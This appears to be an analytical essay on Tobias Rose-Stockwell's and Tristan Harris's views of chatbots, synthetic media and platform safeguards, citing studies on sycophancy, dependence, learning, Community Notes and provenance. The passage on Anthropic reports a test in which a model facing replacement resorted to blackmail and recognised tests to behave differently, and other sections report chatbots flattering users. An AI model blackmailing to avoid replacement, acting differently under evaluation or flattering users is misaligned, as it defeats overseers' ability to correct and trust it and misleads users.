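Data has also begun to flow in the other direction. In *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, Gangwar (2026) reported in June that Meta would use people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to personalize both its feeds and its chatbot's replies. For Meta's users, it no longer makes complete sense to compare the chatbot and the feed as separate products, because what they say to the chatbot in private can influence what an engagement-ranked feed shows them.

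An ad-free chatbot is not necessarily private either. IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found that six of nine AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). Rose-Stockwell's objection to Harris still holds for Claude and ChatGPT's more expensive plans, but no longer for the free version of ChatGPT, where most people encounter chatbots.

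### What agreeable chatbots do to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. To test the effects of flattery, they ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, who received either sycophantic or more neutral replies about a conflict with another person. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a live chatbot.

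People who got the sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The study is good evidence for Harris's claim that an agreeable chatbot has a competitive advantage, but weaker evidence of lasting harm, because the researchers measured intentions right after the conversation and did not track how the quarrels ended.

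In a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different types of conversation. Those who used it most each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot, and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

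JCOTS is similarly cautious. Its report lists sycophancy and features that prolong conversations among the risky elements of chatbot design, but finds little evidence so far that they cause harm across a population. The report also cites grave individual cases. The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises within a year, and OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits as of November 2025. However, the lawsuits are only allegations, and the count of crises doesn't show how many would have happened without chatbots.

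The forecast of greater intimacy applies most literally to romance. For *Your kid will probably date an AI, and other terrifying thoughts*, Rose-Stockwell (2025) interviewed Justin McLeod, the founder of the dating app Hinge. Apart from the prediction in the title, Rose-Stockwell offers no answers of his own in his notes for the episode. He writes that he pressed McLeod on the risk that people will replace human relationships with AI, on how much autonomy they give to algorithms, and on what responsible design might look like. They also discussed how business incentives affect such systems. McLeod had already objected to Zuckerberg's suggestion that AI could fill a shortage of friends, as Fortune reported. However, he does not object to all uses of AI in romance. Ten days after the episode, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Hinge's founder and CEO is stepping down*, reported that McLeod was leaving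 to start an "AI-first" dating app.

### Helping beginners and delegating thought

Rose-Stockwell also defended chatbots after Harris warned that companies would replace junior staff with AI. Referring to studies he didn't name, he said that ChatGPT brings less skilled workers up to about the average, while experts lose time editing its output and fitting it into their routines. He called it "quite an egalitarian technology" for this reason.

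The claim about beginners has good support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The less skilled became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The closest evidence that experts lose time is a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. But they used tools from early 2025, and programming tools have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to the present.

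This doesn't resolve Harris's worry about jobs. If an assistant makes a beginner nearly as good as an average worker, an employer might hire more beginners or decide it needs fewer people overall. Harris said entry-level work had already fallen by 13 percent. The agents in the study already had jobs, so the results can't show which effect is larger.

Beginners also have the most left to learn, so they may have the most to lose if delegating thought to machines weakens judgment, as Rose-Stockwell's notes for the Haidt episode warn. The study people most often cite for this is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, from the MIT Media Lab. *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025), from the University of Cape Town, recounts that people who relied on a language model to write essays showed less originality and remembered less of their own work. But the study had only 54 participants, and only 18 returned for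 the last session.

A larger experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), provides firmer evidence about schoolwork. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version set up as a tutor, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent. But on an exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI.

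The experiment covered one school subject over a few sessions, so it can't show whether an adult who already writes well loses the ability by handing the work to a machine, which is closer to what the episode notes describe. The tutor version, which gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, suggests that the damage is avoidable. Students who used it did 127 percent better during practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

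## The safeguards Rose-Stockwell favors

Rose-Stockwell has not set out one overall plan for generative AI. His remedies are scattered across *Outrage Machine* and the interviews about it, which mostly concern social media, and an October 2025 talk with Tristan Harris, in which Harris proposed most of the measures. In The Jordan Harbinger Show's *Dismantling the Outrage Machine*, Rose-Stockwell said that AI would divide people through the same channels that already carry their news, so he wanted to fix social media first.

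### Remedies from the book

Much of the book's advice to individuals is about reducing exposure. In a passage that the website Big Think reprinted, Rose-Stockwell (2023) suggests questions for people to ask themselves while scrolling, such as whether a problem is real or just gets a lot of coverage, and whether they regret the time spent. He advises those who don't like their answers to delete the app for a week. He also recommends choosing wire services over opinion journalism, and arguing with people in terms of their own values. For example, a parent who wants guns kept out of schools might tell a gun owner who values liberty that children should be free from the fear of guns.

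Rose-Stockwell wants platforms to add friction, meaning small obstacles to sharing. He told Denizen that a good book passing from friend to friend is a healthy kind of virality, while very fast sharing favors emotional posts without context. His example is WhatsApp, which lowered its limit on forwarding a message from 250 groups to five. He connects this change to the ethnic violence in Myanmar, but WhatsApp introduced the limit after mob killings in India in 2018, and the rumors in Myanmar spread mainly on Facebook. WhatsApp later let users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times, and said in April 2020 that the number of such messages had fallen by 70 percent. That figure covers true messages as well as false ones.

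Friction may reduce the amount of content people share without improving its quality. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025) found this in a simulation reported in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*. The average quality of posts rose only when the friction included teaching users to recognize good ones. They propose a field experiment to test whether real users behave the same way.

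Rose-Stockwell puts more faith in sourcing. In The Unmistakable Creative's *How Tech Amplifies Discontent, Disrupts Democracy* (2023), he describes moderating a WhatsApp group of about 250 people in New York early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when members were passing on rumors of martial law. He banned memes and speculation, allowed questions, and required a primary source for every claim. He estimates that this removed 80 to 90 percent of the bad information. But he treated moderating as nearly a full-time job, and a language model can now write a plausible source for a false claim, so on a large platform somebody would have to check the sources too.

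The book also proposes that platforms adopt constitutions that users can amend and a transparent ranking system that favors statistical facts over emotional anecdotes. McBain, reviewing it in the New Statesman, asked who would determine what is accurate. Rose-Stockwell told Denizen that somebody always decides how information spreads, and that the platforms' designers do so now. He cites as a precedent the case of Charles Coughlin, a priest whose antisemitic broadcasts reached millions of American homes in the 1930s until, by Rose-Stockwell's account, the government refused him a license. The the precedent is odd because Rose-Stockwell wants governments to regulate the design of platforms and leave content alone, whereas the objection to Coughlin was to what he said.

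Rose-Stockwell also wants to reform Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. He expects greater liability to make companies improve their designs, but it might make them delete anything that could get them sued, which is the case-by-case policing he hopes to avoid. His argument for some kind of regulation is stronger. A platform that adds friction can lose users to one that doesn't, as WhatsApp might to Telegram, so he thinks an outside authority has to set the same rule for all platforms.

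### A careful developer

In the talk that the Center for Humane Technology rebroadcast, Rose-Stockwell said developers need to make AI systems safe before releasing them to the widest audience. He didn't see how anyone could do this unless a safety-minded company built leading models, searched them aggressively for flaws, and published the results. He was defending Anthropic, where his wife works, as he disclosed in the episode.

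Harris applauded Anthropic's research but replied that a company known for safety can give people a false sense of security. They may assume the problem is being handled and deploy the technology as fast as possible, even in military systems. He repeated a joke that the AI safety movement has done more than anyone to accelerate AI risk, since OpenAI and then Anthropic were started by people who thought others were building AI unsafely. He also said that Anthropic's latest model resorted to blackmail less often than its predecessor in a test where it faced replacement, but was better at recognizing tests and behaving differently in them. A good result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

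Yet Harris also gave a better defense of Anthropic than Rose-Stockwell had. He said that arguments about the dangers of AI had not persuaded companies or governments to slow down, but that published evidence of models misbehaving might. This defense holds even if Anthropic's own models are unsafe, as long as other people act on the company's findings.

Rose-Stockwell weakened his own proposal by admitting that when Claude refused a request, he went straight to ChatGPT, which he called the most permissive. He added that people can run increasingly capable models on their own computers, and that nobody will be able to restrict their use once they are available. Someone who wants a deepfake needs only one tool that will make it, even if most companies test their products carefully.

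### Harris's list and Rose-Stockwell's questions

Harris's list relies more on governments. He wants protection for whistleblowers, basic liability laws for AI, limits on companion chatbots for children, mandatory testing and transparency, and a minimal agreement with China to guard against the worst outcomes. Rose-Stockwell first raised the libertarian argument that regulation takes power away from consumers, then said Harris's ideas were starting to sound like "a real pragmatic set of possible solutions".

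Parts of the list were already becoming law. In the weeks before the episode, California's governor signed one act that protects whistleblowers at large AI developers and another that requires companion chatbots to remind children at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. The agreement with China is much harder to achieve. Harris cites as a precedent the understanding between presidents Biden and Xi that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but neither country gave up any commercial advantage by accepting it.

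Rose-Stockwell also asked what measure of information quality or relationship quality would suit chatbots, and wanted the principles in a form that a product manager could start using. Harris's experience suggests caution about such measures. He had campaigned for platforms to value "time well spent" over time spent, and Facebook adopted the phrase and changed its metrics. According to Harris, the new metrics rewarded comment threads, and the most heated threads did best.

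Rose-Stockwell also asked whether social media companies might have incentives to "bend back towards reality". Harris thought that once people clearly couldn't tell what was true, they would demand feeds sorted by trust, and creators would compete to be trustworthy. His prediction resembles Rose-Stockwell's history of the penny press, in which readers abandoned papers that had fooled them. But it depends on people minding being fooled, and many Sora users enjoyed the fakes.

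### Bridging-based ranking

One of Harris's suggestions for measuring quality was bridging-based ranking, which orders content by approval from people who usually disagree, instead of by total engagement. He credited the idea to the work of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. An essay published by Nieman Lab compares engagement ranking to climate change because the ranking raises tensions overall, even though it may be impossible to blame it for a particular outbreak of violence.

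The best-known working example is Community Notes on X. Users write corrections to posts, and other users rate them. The software then models each rating roughly like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model infers raters' viewpoints from patterns in their past ratings. If only one camp likes a note, the model attributes most of that support to shared viewpoint, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. Suppose that 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other. One note pleases all 80 and none of the 20, while a second pleases 70 percent of each group. The first wins a simple vote by 80 to 70. In a simplified version of the model that counts the two camps equally, the second wins with an average approval of 70 percent to 50 percent.

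In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed notes, comparing posts that received a visible note with similar posts that didn't. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46 percent and likes by about 44 percent. But over a post's whole life, reposts fell by less than 12 percent, because most of the spread had happened before the note appeared. A hoaxer who can generate a new version of a clip every few minutes would make that delay worse.

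This is evidence for attaching corrections that both camps accept, but ranking a feed the same way might not work as well. In the nearest test of a feed, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Moving posts hostile to political opponents or democratic norms further down warmed people's feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. But demoting hostile posts is different from promoting posts that both sides like. A bridging feed might even spread some fakes further, since the AI-made falsehoods that Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied on X tended to be entertaining and cheerful, which can appeal to both camps.

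A search found no statement in which Rose-Stockwell endorses bridging-based ranking by name, though he has praised Community Notes, which uses it. In *How to Stop Misinformation's Spread Before It's Even Shared*, Diresta and Rose-Stockwell (2021) cited Birdwatch, the early version of Community Notes, as a step toward open and auditable fact-checking. They also cited a study of 1,128 people in which groups as small as ten judged whether articles were false about as well as professionals. In the Human Rights Foundation's *Targeted* (2023), he called the direction of Community Notes "promising". Each time, he praised fact-checking by ordinary users, which a site could have without the bridging formula.

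### Provenance and labels

Provenance is verifiable information about where a piece of media came from and how it was altered. The main technical standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or AI generator computes a hash, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the image. It records the hash along with which device or program made the file, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. An editing program can add a signed record of its changes.

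The signature shows who vouches for the record, but not that the scene was real. A camera could sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing a deepfake.

The record is also easy to lose. It is usually stored in the file as metadata, which many platforms discard when they compress an upload into a new file. A screenshot never contains it. Developers can add an invisible watermark to the pixels that points to a stored copy of the record. The watermark survives compression better than metadata does, although a determined forger may be able to damage it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video carrying this kind of metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

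Lawmakers have started to require both marks and labels. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make their generators' output detectable by machine, with extra time for systems already on the market. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose it. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day and requires large providers to embed hidden provenance data in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to show users any provenance data they find and forbid them from knowingly removing it. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. None of these laws can force compliance from an anonymous hoaxer who runs a model on a home computer.

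Labels can also make people doubt true headlines. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*, tested them on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people less willing to believe or share it, whether it was true or false, though the effect was only about a third as large as that of labeling it "false". This could hurt honest publishers as more of them use AI for routine editing.

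A search found nothing Rose-Stockwell has said about signed metadata or AI labels. Both fit his emphasis on sourcing, but that doesn't mean he endorses them.

### Humane evals

An eval is a standard test of an AI system. Developers already use evals to check, for example, whether a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon. When Rose-Stockwell asked for principles that product managers could use, Harris described a project at the Center for Humane Technology called "humane evals", which would simulate a person using a chatbot for a year or two to see whether that person became more dependent on it or more attached to it. The project was still in progress, and Harris asked for help with it. Rose-Stockwell didn't comment on the design.

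The four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier couldn't separate the effects of heavy use from its causes. A simulation can avoid this problem by giving identical users the same number of hours with two versions of a chatbot and comparing the results.

A language model playing a lonely teenager has no life outside the conversation to neglect. It may only act out what its training data suggest about lonely teenagers, so researchers would need to follow real users for many months to check whether simulated users predict how real ones behave. HumaneBench, a separate project, avoids this problem by scoring chatbots' answers directly in about 800 scenarios, but it can't show how a relationship with a chatbot develops over a year.

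### Is the remedy elusive?

Kirkus Reviews (2023) judged that *Outrage Machine* diagnoses the illness capably "but the remedy remains elusive". It compared outrage to an addiction, which people overcome only if they admit they have a problem, and doubted that the chronically outraged would do so. Plough complained that the solutions take up "only two brief chapters" and are sometimes clichéd. Publishers Weekly was more positive, calling the book a "masterful appraisal", but it was praising the diagnosis.

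Kirkus's criticism is right about the advice to individuals, since people who follow a book's advice to delete an app for a week are probably not the ones keeping the outrage going. It is less fair to friction and other design changes, which affect people whether or not they want to change. Someone has to impose those changes, however, and Rose-Stockwell's proposal of an outside authority depends on political will.

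The measures also vary in how well they fit his argument about synthetic content:

| Safeguard | Who proposed it | Premise it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and sourcing rules | Rose-Stockwell | Ranking spreads provocative fakes |
| Testing by a careful developer | Rose-Stockwell | Fakes are cheap, but only where developers refuse to make them |
| Harris's list | Harris | None directly, though liability could discourage some fakes |
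| Bridging-based ranking | Harris, in their talk | Ranking spreads provocative fakes |
| Provenance and labels | Neither | People can't spot fakes, and come to doubt genuine evidence |
| Humane evals | Harris | None; they concern dependence on chatbots |

Rose-Stockwell's proposals are strongest on distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan considered the real bottleneck. None of them is likely to make fakes expensive again. Their largest gap concerns doubt, even though his premise about doubt is the part of his case that best withstands objections. Labeling fakes doesn't help a witness whose genuine video people refuse to believe. Signed metadata from the camera could prove that the footage is real if platforms preserved it. But if signed video became normal, people might become more suspicious of unsigned video, including genuine footage from phones too old to sign it.
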